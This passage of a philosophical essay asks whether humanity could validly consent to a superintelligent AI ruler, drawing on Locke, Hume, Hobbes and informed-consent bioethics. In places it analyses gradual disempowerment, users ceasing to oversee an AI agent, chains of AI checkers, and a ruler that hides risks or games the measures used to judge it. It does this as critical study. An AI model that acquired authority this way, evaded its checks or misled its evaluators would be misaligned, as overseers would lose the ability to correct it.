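Ben complains that the yes voters are imposing a ruler on him. Ana can reply that he seems to be imposing something much worse on them. Suppose her daughter has a cancer that the ruler could cure. If enough people vote no, the girl dies. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so if the ruler could have cured it at once, a ten-year delay would lead to about 100 million deaths.

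A superintelligence could prevent some of these deaths without gaining any power over Ben, for example by designing a drug and giving the formula to human doctors. The deaths that count against refusing the charter are those that only a ruler could prevent, perhaps by imposing a quarantine on every country or disarming states that were about to fight. *Against Against Handover* adds the danger of human tyranny. It argues that once AI can replace soldiers, a small group that controls the AI could seize power permanently, and a would-be dictator "only needs to win once". If that is right, a vote against the charter exposes Ana to the risk of a human ruler whom she didn't choose either, and who would probably be worse.

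To impose on someone, in this sense, is to make her worse off than she would be in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. The two sides disagree about what the baseline is. If it is what people have now, the charter makes Ben worse off by taking away his share in government, but refusing it doesn't make Ana worse off, because her daughter was already ill. Locke uses this baseline when he argues that people may form a community because everyone else is left as they were. If the baseline is what people could have had, refusal makes Ana worse off, because she loses her daughter.

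The second baseline implies that a man who keeps both his kidneys is imposing on a stranger who needs one, which few people would accept. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible" but would not order the transplant, and McFall died soon afterwards. By contrast, in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the US Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine for a man who refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. The difference is that Jacobson might have infected his neighbours, whereas Shimp had not made his cousin ill. Ben's refusal seems closer to Shimp's. He may be wrong to refuse, as the judge thought Shimp was, but it does not follow that others may compel him.

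The present is also an unsafe baseline, because people may have things they have no right to. Abolition left slaveholders worse off, but they had no complaint, since they had no right to what they lost. So the comparison has to be with what people are entitled to, and the two sides disagree about that. *Against Against Handover* treats the state as a service provider. On that view, Ben is entitled to good service but not to a particular provider, so a better provider takes nothing that belongs to him. But if he is entitled to a share in making the laws he lives under, the charter takes that share, even if it improves everything else in his life. Better forecasts of what the ruler would achieve cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides could agree on every forecast.

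They also disagree about the facts of the baseline, above all about whether superintelligence is coming regardless. Teslo describes a man at one of the big AI companies who expected permanent rule by AI. He didn't prefer it, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he considered AI rule much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die. Compared with extinction, the charter imposes very little. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an opinion piece, goes further, arguing that any legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such systems at all. On that view, the fair comparison is with a world in which nobody had built one. The builders are then partly responsible for the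 dangers Ben would face by refusing, so they have little standing to use those dangers as an argument against him. Ana's position is different because she built nothing, and the danger to her is the same whoever created it.

Locke's baseline lets Ben stay out, but it gives him no right to a veto that would stop Ana and the other yes voters from accepting the ruler for themselves. The remaining dispute is over things that people cannot have separately, such as a stable climate, control of dangerous pathogens and peace between armed states. Ana's daughter could have her cure without Ben's agreement, but the ruler would need authority over his country too in order to end war.

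## Silence, residence and accepted defaults

In the world vote, 1.8 billion adults don't vote. If officials counted their silence as agreement, support for the charter would rise from 56% of adults to 86%. Supporters could even claim that Ben agrees, however he voted, if he keeps living under the ruler and using its roads and hospitals. Both claims appeal to tacit consent.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

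In sections 119 to 122 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws. Owning land there, taking a room for a week, or "barely travelling freely on the highway" is enough. He adds that, in effect, so is simply being in the territory.

Locke also says this consent binds people to obey only while the enjoyment lasts, so a landowner who sells his estate may join another commonwealth or help to found one on unoccupied land. Living quietly under a country's laws does not make someone a member of its society, because membership takes an express promise. Under the charter, Ben would be like a foreigner who spends his whole life abroad, obliged to obey but never a member. But Locke let people end this duty by leaving, and Ben would have no other country to move to, so his duty would in practice last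 for life.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country can express consent only if a person believes he has a choice. Most people think they owe allegiance to their government by birth, so they do not see themselves as choosing. Many could not leave anyway. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to emigrate. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he would drown if he left.

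The comparison fits the charter better than it fits Hume's peasant, because the peasant could at least walk to a border. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Nobody could do this under a ruler of the whole planet, since nobody would be coming from outside its rule.

Most political philosophers have sided with Hume, but Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defends the older view. He borrows another of Locke's examples, in which a man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see and stays willingly because he wants to be there. Puryear concludes that people remain in a country voluntarily if they want to remain, and he thinks most residents of liberal democracies do. He also thinks people can consent without intending to. When he visited Barbados, he read a sign at the port saying that entering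 the terminal counted as consent to a search. He walked in only to reach the town, but he thinks he plainly consented.

No sign tells people who grow up in a country that living there means submitting to its laws. Puryear answers that educated adults know they submit to a foreign country's laws by going there, so they ought to realize that staying at home has the same effect. That inference depends on there being other jurisdictions to visit, and so does his point about wanting to stay. An American who would rather live in Ohio than Ontario has a preference between two places with different governments, but someone who wants to stay on Earth may simply want to live. If that were consent, anyone who enjoyed life would consent to whoever ruled the planet. Puryear himself accepts that wants produced by brainwashing don't count, which would matter a good deal under a ruler able to shape what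 people want.

### When silence counts

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), Simmons gives an example of consent by silence. Chairman Jones proposes moving the next board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, so the members have a duty to attend on Tuesday.

The members' silence counts as consent because the situation meets five conditions. They know that Jones is asking for their consent. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it. They know when that period ends. Objecting is reasonably easy, which it would not be if tradition required objectors to do a back handspring. Finally, objecting does not have severe consequences for them, as it would if Jones were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected.

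Locke's traveller meets almost none of these conditions, since nobody asks him anything. Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent with acts that merely "imply" it. A person who joins a baseball game may have a duty to accept the umpire's decisions, but because of fairness to the other players, not because he agreed to obey the umpire. Similarly, Ben may owe something in return for using the ruler's hospitals, but that doesn't mean he has agreed to the ruler's authority.

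A state could try to turn residence into a real sign of consent by asking people outright. In Plato's *Crito*, the laws of Athens claim to do this. Every Athenian who reaches manhood may inspect the city's institutions and, if he dislikes them, leave with all his property. Simmons accepts that a formal choice like this could meet the conditions about knowledge and timing, but doubts that it could meet the condition about what people would lose by refusing. Most people value home, family and friends more than anything else they have, and they can't take these with them when they leave.

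A superintelligent ruler could run the procedure far better than Athens did. It could write to all adults in their own languages, allow a year for replies, accept a spoken "no" as an objection and punish nobody for objecting. But if objectors remain under the ruler's authority, their objections have no effect, and other people may keep quiet only because they see that objecting is pointless. If the ruler releases objectors, they need a territory or an exemption, which brings back the difficulties of secession and reserved subjects.

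If a single objection can stop the ruler from taking power, the procedure is a unanimity rule. NATO uses such a rule for some of its texts. Officials circulate a draft with a deadline, and the text passes if no member government objects before then. Each of the 32 governments employs diplomats to watch for deadlines and can block the text, so its silence is some evidence of consent. Among 5.9 billion adults, however, somebody would certainly object.

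Some recent defenders of tacit consent do not rely on residence. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke as reasonably presuming that people have actually consented unless evidence shows otherwise. On either account, Ben seems not to have consented, because he voted no. The 1.8 billion who stayed at home are harder to classify. Presuming that they agree is reasonable only if people who stay silent usually do agree, and experiments on default options give some reason to doubt that.

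A default is whatever happens if a person does nothing. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% chose to donate. Silence under the opt-out rule was therefore a fairly good guide to what people would choose if asked, but a poor one under the opt-in rule, which the study could show only because it included the third group.

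*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a change that leaves people's options the same, though it varied a lot between studies. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as something they already had. Advice from a superintelligence with an excellent record would be a very strong recommendation, and after a few years of following it people would also think of it as normal.

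Counting the 1.8 billion as yes voters would let whoever wrote the counting rule decide the result. If the threshold were two-thirds of all adults, the charter would pass with them counted as yes voters and fail without them, although nobody had changed their mind.

### Clicking "I agree"

People now give consent by default most often online. In a clickwrap agreement, the user must tick a box or click a button marked "I agree" before continuing. In a browsewrap agreement, the website links to its terms, usually at the foot of the page, and the terms state that anyone who uses the site accepts them. Browsewrap resembles Locke's example of the highway, since use is supposed to count as agreement.

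If a user has not read a website's terms, US courts generally ask whether the site gave a reasonably careful person adequate notice of them and whether the user then did something that showed agreement. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), Kevin Nguyen sued after the bookseller cancelled his order for two heavily discounted tablets. The company relied on an arbitration clause in its terms of use, which every page of its site linked to. A federal appeals court sided with Nguyen, holding that a link does not give enough notice by itself, even if it is conspicuous and close to the buttons a buyer must click.

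In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), another federal appeals court reached the opposite result. Spencer Meyer had opened an Uber account on his phone, on a screen with a notice that creating an account meant agreeing to the terms of service. He said he had not seen it. The court held that he had agreed to the arbitration clause, because the screen was uncluttered and a reasonable user would have seen the notice. Both courts asked whether the user had a fair opportunity to find the terms, and neither required him to have read them.

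Very few people read the terms and privacy policies they accept online. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested this for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018) by asking 543 students at a US university to sign up to a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its privacy policy would have taken an average reader about half an hour and its terms of service about a quarter of an hour. When the sign-up page let students skip the privacy policy, 74% did. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% accepted them. One clause said that users would pay for the service by giving up their first-born child, and another said that NameDrop could share their data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses.

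The students knew they were in a study, though not what it was about, so they may have been less careful than usual. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen avoided this problem in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) by tracking the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The researchers were testing an idea from economics that a few careful readers protect everyone else, because sellers will not risk losing them by writing bad terms, but one or two in a thousand is probably too few to have that effect.

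Consumers avoid serious harm from standard terms mainly because the stakes are low, courts can strike out outrageous terms, and a dissatisfied customer can usually go elsewhere. No American court would enforce a term that gave NameDrop a user's child. Under the charter, the ruler would have the final say on its own terms, and its subjects could not go elsewhere.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that some private companies already govern people to a degree. Social media platforms, for example, make and enforce the rules for online speech. He considers the defence that users consented to this when they accepted the terms, and rejects it for two reasons. When one person shares her data, the platform can draw conclusions about other people who shared nothing, and she has no authority to accept the consequences for them. Consent is also valid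 only if people have a reasonable alternative, and giving up the digital world is too great a sacrifice to count as one. Lazar doubts that anyone could design a better kind of online consent, but he does not rule it out.

Better notices would not prevent harm to other people. Suppose Ana clicks a button accepting an AI system as the final judge of her disputes. If she then quarrels with Ben over a fence, either the system's ruling does not bind him or her click has taken away his chance to have a human court hear the case.

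### How authority could build up without a decision

In all these examples, somebody at least put terms in front of people, however badly. Hume thought the earliest governments grew without even that. A chieftain gained influence in wartime and ruled "more by persuasion than command". People found his interventions useful, so he intervened more often, and they gradually fell into the habit of going along with him. Hume was willing to call this acquiescence voluntary, "and therefore precarious". The chieftain depended on it until he could use force against those who disobeyed.

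An AI system could acquire authority in much the same way. Suppose a health ministry asks one to recommend how to divide money among hospitals.

1. At first, officials check every recommendation. They overrule one in twenty, then one in two hundred, and eventually the minister signs the list without reading it. The system's advice has become the default.
2. Parliament notices that the signature is a formality and lets the system allocate the money itself, subject to the minister's veto.
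3. The analysts who used to do the work retire, and the ministry doesn't replace them. The office that handled appeals closes because its decisions nearly always agreed with the system's.
4. Ten years later, an opposition party wins an election after promising to put people back in charge. It finds that nobody in the ministry can do the calculations, and that hospitals would go without money while it trained new staff. It drops the promise.

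The minister still has her veto, so the system formally lacks final authority, but in practice it makes the decisions. Neither parliament nor the voters ever chose to give it that power.

There is some evidence for the early steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each of its actions or let it act without asking. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible, but it only works while they can still recognize a mistake.

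People may lose that ability. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

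The power to make rules can also shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. Governments around the world have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to digital platforms. They generally protect the platforms from liability if they promptly take down pirated material. The platforms built automated filters, which remove too much because the platforms want to avoid liability. In Lazar's view, the companies are rewriting copyright law without authorization.

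*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, that need weakens, and people's votes and purchases may carry less weight too. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence legislation. The paper describes a possible mechanism and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

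Rost identifies three ways in which even an AI with a strictly limited mandate could expand it. Legislatures see it perform well in one area and hand it others. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and its success makes them likely to approve afterwards. And because policy areas overlap, a system in charge of one has reasons to intervene in related ones. Rost points out that legislatures may democratically authorize every one of these delegations and still erode their own authority. If a parliament gave up 5% of its remaining decisions each year, it would make fewer than half of its original decisions after 14 years and fewer than a tenth after 45, without its members ever having voted on giving up nine-tenths.

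### Whether repeated choices add up to consent

Ana might reply that nobody forced this on anyone. Parliament voted for every delegation, and voters could have removed its members. Free choices can bind people to a total they never considered. A man who takes out a loan every month for thirty months owes all thirty debts, even if he never added them up and the total horrifies him.

Loans add up because each is already a debt. Permissions to decide particular things do not add up to final authority in the same way, because the person who gave them can still take them back. If a woman gives her neighbour a key, then asks him to pay her bills and later lets him choose the plumber, she has not given him her house, however many errands she adds. To acquire final authority, a superintelligence would need people to give up the right to withdraw their permissions, and none of the earlier permissions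 included giving up that right.

The borrower also signed all thirty loans himself, whereas a gradual handover combines the choices of many people, none of whom agreed to all of it. Patients accept the AI's diagnoses, companies let it hire their staff, and legislators let it set budgets. Locke's premise that one person's consent does not bind another applies here as much as it does to the world vote. Some of these people will also have acted only because others did. When everyone at a concert stands up to see over the row in front, each person stands freely, but nobody chose the result, in which everyone is standing and sees no better than before.

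In the ministry's first year, officials could easily have ignored the system's advice, but very little depended on whether they did. By the tenth year, refusing would have decided who governed the hospitals, but it would also have left patients without care, so the choice no longer met Simmons's condition that objecting must not be ruinous. His condition that people must know their consent is at issue was never met, because the officials thought they were approving a budget.

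Still, repeated choices are some evidence of consent when people can reverse them and sometimes do. Rost notes that legislators can change a central bank's mandate and occasionally do, so it is reasonable to read their usual inaction as acceptance. The same test would work for the ministry. If parliament had taken back one of the system's powers in the last few years, and the hospitals had coped, its decision to leave the others in place would look much more like consent.

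## Agreeing to terms no human can understand

Unlike the health ministry's officials, people in the world vote would know that somebody was asking for their consent. But they would know much less about what they were agreeing to, because the ruler might make its decisions by reasoning that no human could follow. The charter's supporters can point to medicine as a precedent, since patients agree every day to operations they don't understand and surgeons act on that consent.

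### Disclosure and understanding

Medical consent involves disclosure, in which the doctor explains the treatment, and understanding, in which the patient grasps it. Either can happen without the other. A knee surgeon who needs a new knee already understands the operation, while another patient may hear a perfect explanation and understand none of it.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that people use "informed consent" in two senses. In the first, it is an autonomous authorization: a patient who substantially understands a proposal, and whom nobody else controls, intentionally permits a doctor to carry it out. In the second, it is whatever satisfies the rules of the law or the hospital. For example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides after long discussion to give her twin sister a kidney. She has autonomously authorized the operation, but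 her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent for surgery at 21. Conversely, a patient who signs because the doctor told him to may satisfy every rule without authorizing anything. An honest count of the world vote would show consent only in the sense of satisfying the rules.

Most patients seem to fall well short of full understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) describes patients' grasp of the basic components of consent as limited. In *Informed consent for clinical treatment in low-income setting*, only 21.7% of patients' responses showed appropriate recall of the risks of their surgery, though some patients may have understood the risks when they signed and forgotten them later. *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (Millum and Bromwich, 2021) cites a study of US cancer patients in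 clinical trials, in which 29% wrongly believed that the trial treatment had already proved to be the best for their type of cancer and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent required patients to understand everything doctors ought to tell them, much medical treatment would lack it.

Millum and Bromwich think a patient can give valid consent without understanding the risks. Disclosure has a separate purpose, which is to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by controlling the information. Suppose an experimental drug has risks A, B and C. In one trial, nobody has discovered C yet, and the researcher tells a volunteer about A and B and warns that there may be unknown risks. In another, the researcher says the same things but knows about C. The two volunteers understand the same facts, but only the first volunteer's consent seems valid, because the second researcher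 hid a known risk.

Their low standard of understanding helps the charter at first, since "The system will have the last word on everything" is easier to grasp than most consent forms. In an example from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, also by Millum and Bromwich, a patient named Vincent agrees to let his doctor put a needle into his arm for a biopsy. He imagines an ordinary thin needle, but she uses a much wider one that he would have refused. He consented to the wide one if he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, even if he had never heard of that type, but not if he took it to mean the thin kind. Ana could likewise consent to measures that nobody has yet imagined, provided she really meant "anything". Many other yes voters will have had something narrower in mind, such as better hospitals and fewer wars.

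Disclosure is more of a problem. On this account, whoever receives consent must share what they know if they have reason to think it relevant and the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. In the world vote the superintelligence receives the consent, and it might know of a risk that it cannot explain to any human. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who describes risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls his information just as much as if she had told him nothing. But she could have found a translator, while the superintelligence might have no way to explain the risk.

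Even if a superintelligence could not describe a risk to voters, it could tell them that the risk exists and estimate how likely it is and how bad they would think it. *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that some philosophers regard consent as valid when patients know that they understand poorly and agree anyway. A voter who accepted an indescribable risk this way would be in much the same position as a research volunteer who accepts unknown risks, except that she would have to trust the system's estimate.

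### Why ignorance is acceptable in surgery

A woman may sign the consent form for her knee replacement without understanding the surgeon's explanation. Her ignorance is tolerable largely because of facts that don't depend on what she understands. Hospitals have records of earlier operations, so the surgeon knows that about one patient in a hundred gets a serious infection. Independent surgeons can examine the same scans and advise her against the operation. The procedure is limited to one knee and takes an afternoon. If the surgeon is negligent, she can sue him in a court that he doesn't run.

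The charter as written would offer none of these protections. Nobody could know the risk rates, because no superintelligence has ever governed anyone. The ruler's powers would be unlimited and no court would have authority over its decisions, but that results from how its supporters wrote the charter. A narrower charter could restore limits and legal remedies, though the system would then no longer have final authority.

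Independent experts are the one protection that fails because the ruler is more intelligent than people, though they could still check some of the ruler's work. Some problems, such as crosswords, are hard to solve but easy to check, and doctors could count how many patients recovered without understanding the ruler's medical research. But human economists probably could not tell whether its thirty-year plan for the economy was the best available, or whether the plan had an undisclosed purpose.

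According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent tends to increase when an intervention is riskier, has more impact or depends more on disputed values, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest or less supervision. The charter carries high risk, would have a large impact and depends heavily on disputed values, and no one would supervise its ruler.

Supporters could reply that people need to understand less when the terms are good. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer defend a version of this for medical research, according to PRIMR's *From the Director Informed Consent Fair Transaction and Fond Remembrance*. They think the understanding required should depend on a study's risks and benefits, and that it is unfair to exclude people from a study that is good for them because they failed to understand it. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan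 takes a similar view, but only where a reliable and independent judgement has found that the trial's benefits to the participant justify its risks. The charter's supporters would need somebody to make that judgement, but the ruler outthinks the experts who might do so.

Ben probably understands the charter no better than Ana does, but ignorance undermines her consent more than it undermines his refusal. Refusal leaves a person's rights as they were, so it requires less understanding than consent does. If a patient refuses an operation because of a simple misunderstanding, the surgeon may explain the operation again but may not force the patient to have it.

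### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond human minds

A voter might fail to understand the ruler for two reasons. Rost calls reasoning opaque if people cannot see it or lack the tools to interpret it, but could follow it if they had access. He calls it incomprehensible if human minds could not follow it even with complete access.

Opacity already causes trouble in courts. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as long as they also received warnings about its limitations. The developer kept its method secret, but COMPAS is a simple statistical model that anyone with the formula and some training could follow. Researchers later compared its predictions with what the defendants went on to do and found, without needing the formula, that it predicted no better than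 untrained volunteers who had only a little information.

Rost thinks that a superintelligence's reasoning would normally be incomprehensible to humans. He argues that if its advantage comes from thinking in ways that humans can't, it would lose that advantage by reasoning in ways they could follow. But a system could also outperform people by reading everything, never getting tired and taking a million ordinary steps while a human takes ten. No single person could follow a million steps, but a large team could check a random sample of them. Rost accepts that if opacity turns out to be the real barrier, an important part of his case against the legitimacy of such a ruler becomes an engineering problem.

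Voters could ask for a charter that requires the ruler to open its records to human inspectors. This would be useful if the ruler's reasoning were merely hidden, but if humans couldn't understand the reasoning, inspectors would learn little even with full access.

Rost is concerned with the political philosopher John Rawls's requirement that rulers justify their power by reasons citizens can assess, but a person can still consent to follow a decision-maker whose reasons she can't assess. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize her doctor to make every decision about her treatment. Bioethicists usually discourage such blanket consent, but find it easier to accept when the patient can take back control by asking.

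### Surprising moves and predictable results

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could make such predictions could also make the same decisions as the superintelligence, and so would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

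The paper is about safety and does not discuss consent. In an interview, *Despite Doomsday Warnings*, Yampolskiy complains that AI companies are "running an experiment on 8 billion people" and doubts that any of them consented. His two claims suggest an argument against the charter. Consent must be informed, and nobody can be informed about behaviour that nobody can predict, so nobody can consent to be ruled by a superintelligence.

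The proof is too weak to support this conclusion. It shows at most that people cannot predict every decision, and a patient can consent to surgery without predicting every movement of her surgeon's hands. Yampolskiy himself says that better-than-random forecasts remain possible, a point that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats. In one of his examples, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win, and it did. A club player who faces a modern chess engine can't guess its moves but can be nearly certain of losing. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who describes a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

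Government is less predictable than chess because its aims are less definite. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and any beginner can recognize checkmate. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Even voters who were certain that the ruler would achieve this goal would not know whether the better world would include their religion, language or country.

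People also care how a ruler achieves its goals. Nobody minds how many pawns a chess engine gives up on the way to checkmate. But if a ruler eliminated malaria by moving forty million people out of their villages, those people would have lost their homes, even though the ruler's prediction about malaria was correct. Yampolskiy observes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Voters therefore need some assurance about the kinds of decisions the ruler will make, though they don't have to predict each one.

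### Agreeing to goals and limits

One possible assurance is a charter that sets out the ruler's goals and lists things it may never do. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. For example, a patient consents to a knee replacement without approving each stitch.

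Limits on what a superintelligence may do would probably reassure voters more than goals for it to pursue, because people can understand a limit without understanding the ruler. For example, "It may not imprison anyone unless a human jury has convicted them" rules out many surprises, and a prisoner's family would notice if the ruler broke it. "It may not treat anyone unfairly" offers much less protection, because the ruler would decide what is unfair.

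Even clear limits may mean different things to the people who agree to them. British officials and Māori chiefs, for example, understood the Treaty of Waitangi differently, partly because its English and Māori texts differed. A list of limits also covers only the dangers its drafters could imagine. They might forbid the ruler to censor newspapers but not foresee that it could make some subjects so tedious that nobody wrote about them. A benevolent ruler would respect the purpose of the rule as well as its wording, but voters who relied on its benevolence would again be trusting its character.

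Voters also could not easily check that the system has the goals written in the charter. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, a computer science result showing that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. The theorem doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a program designed to make such proofs possible. But today's most capable AI systems develop through training, and Rost notes that the methods for examining them identify individual features without explaining decisions.

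### Agreeing on the strength of a track record

Voters could ignore the system's reasoning and judge it by its results. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems to allow this. On his view, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at acting on the reasons they already have than they would by deciding for themselves. Someone with a pollen allergy has a reason to avoid pollen. If she breathes more easily when she follows an allergist's instructions, she should follow them, even if she can't explain why they work.

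To use such a test, people have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Rost thinks this becomes extremely difficult with a superintelligence, because its actions may change so much that nobody can reconstruct the alternative, and because it may be able to anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. If the ruler reports that happiness has risen by 10%, somebody has to decide whether its survey measures happiness, and the ruler may be the only one able to tell.

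A record from before the vote avoids some of these difficulties, because human institutions would have kept it and other countries would provide comparisons. Suppose the system has drawn up 10,000 hospital budgets without a disaster. If the risk of a disaster were about 3 in 10,000 per budget, it would still have a 5% chance of a clean record, by the same formula that gave the chance of a unanimous vote. Statisticians would therefore treat any rate up to that as consistent with the record, and a ruler making 10,000 comparable decisions a year could still cause about three disasters annually.

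Even this calculation depends on the ruler's decisions resembling hospital budgets. A ruler would also have to settle border disputes, write criminal law and decide how many resources to leave for future generations, and competence at one kind of task may not carry over to another. Officials were also able to correct the system while it was building its record, so the record reflects the combined performance of the system and its overseers, and the charter would remove the overseers.

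Letting the system rule one willing country for twenty years would give much better evidence than its record of advice. The country's neighbours would provide a comparison, and doctors, journalists and emigrants could report on how people lived. But the trial couldn't show how the system would behave once there were no independent countries left, or whether it could keep peace between armed states.

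### Relying on an interpreter

A patient who can't follow her surgeon may ask a friend who is a doctor to explain. An interpreter for the charter would have to understand the system, report on it honestly and be independent of it. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone could do this, saying in the *Despite Doomsday Warnings* interview that nobody can meaningfully explain something with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves), or that if they could, nobody would understand the explanation, "because the explanation is the model itself".

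An explanation that left nothing out would be beyond human understanding, but useful explanations leave out almost everything. Yampolskiy himself points out that people can usually predict the outcome of common physical processes without knowing what particular atoms do. A voter who wants to know whether the ruler would close her village school doesn't need a trillion numbers, but she does need an interpreter who knows which omissions matter, and she can't check whether the interpreter knows this.

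Human interpreters might be able to explain the system's reasoning if it were opaque but still within human understanding. If it were beyond human understanding, the interpreter would have to be another AI. An AI as capable as the ruler could follow its reasoning, but people would understand the interpreter no better than the ruler and would need some reason to trust it. People could check a weaker AI more easily, but it might miss parts of the ruler's reasoning.

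Engineers could try to bridge the gap with a series of systems, each slightly more capable than the one that checks it, with humans checking the weakest. Errors would accumulate. If each of ten checks were 99% reliable and all of them had to succeed, the series would be about 90% reliable. At 95% each, it would be about 60%.

Several rival interpreters would be safer than one. If three interpreters each had a 10% chance of missing a hidden danger in the charter, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if they had learned from the same data or shared a flaw, the chance of all three missing it could be as high as 10%. Voters would have to rely on someone to confirm that the interpreters were independent.

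Interpreters could be most useful for checking what the system had disclosed. An interpreter that couldn't judge whether the charter was wise might still discover that the system knew of a serious risk and had not mentioned it. But an AI that could make the charter clear to 5.9 billion adults would probably also be very good at persuading them, and most voters could not easily tell which it was doing.

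## Agreement under threat and under persuasion

Some voters would support the ruler without understanding it because they feared the alternative. The man Teslo met at an AI company, for example, preferred permanent rule by AI to everyone dying. Teslo reports that people in San Francisco constantly discuss the probability of human extinction, and that many put it at 10% or higher. The charter's supporters could campaign on that fear by telling voters that humanity may perish unless they accept this ruler. Someone who votes yes for that reason may understand the question and still not have been free to vote no.

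### Hobbes and the robber

Hobbes argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, "Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts", that promises made from fear are binding wherever no law forbids them. A man who promises an enemy a ransom has agreed to exchange money for his life. A weak prince must likewise keep a bad peace treaty with a strong one. Even inside a state, someone who buys his life from a thief with a promise must pay until the civil law releases him.

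In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of the same book, Hobbes applies this to governments. People who found a state together are afraid of one another, and people who surrender to a conqueror are afraid of him. "In both cases they do it for fear", so if fear made promises void, nobody would have a duty to obey any government. A captive's duty begins when he promises obedience in return for his life and physical liberty. Victory alone gives the conqueror no right to rule, and a captive still in chains owes him nothing and may kill him to escape.

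On this theory, agreeing out of terror would bind Ana as firmly as agreeing calmly. She would keep the right to resist if the ruler tried to kill, wound or imprison her, because Hobbes thinks nobody can give that up. His exception for civil law might also help her, because the state she lives under on the day of the vote could pass a law releasing its citizens from promises made under threat. But the ruler could repeal that law once it had final authority.

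Most people think that a robber who says "your money or your life" gains no right to the money he is given. Locke says in the *Second Treatise* that a robber who holds a dagger to a man's throat and makes him sign over his estate plainly gains no title to it. Hobbes could reply that the victim did choose, since he preferred poverty to death. That is true, but a sensible choice need not give anyone else a right, so the robber would still have to return the estate.

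Hobbes's argument is more convincing for the founders of states. If fear alone invalidated agreements, nobody could validly hire a locksmith after a burglary. But the locksmith didn't cause the customer's fear, and Hobbes treats it as irrelevant whether the other party to an agreement did.

### When a proposal is a threat

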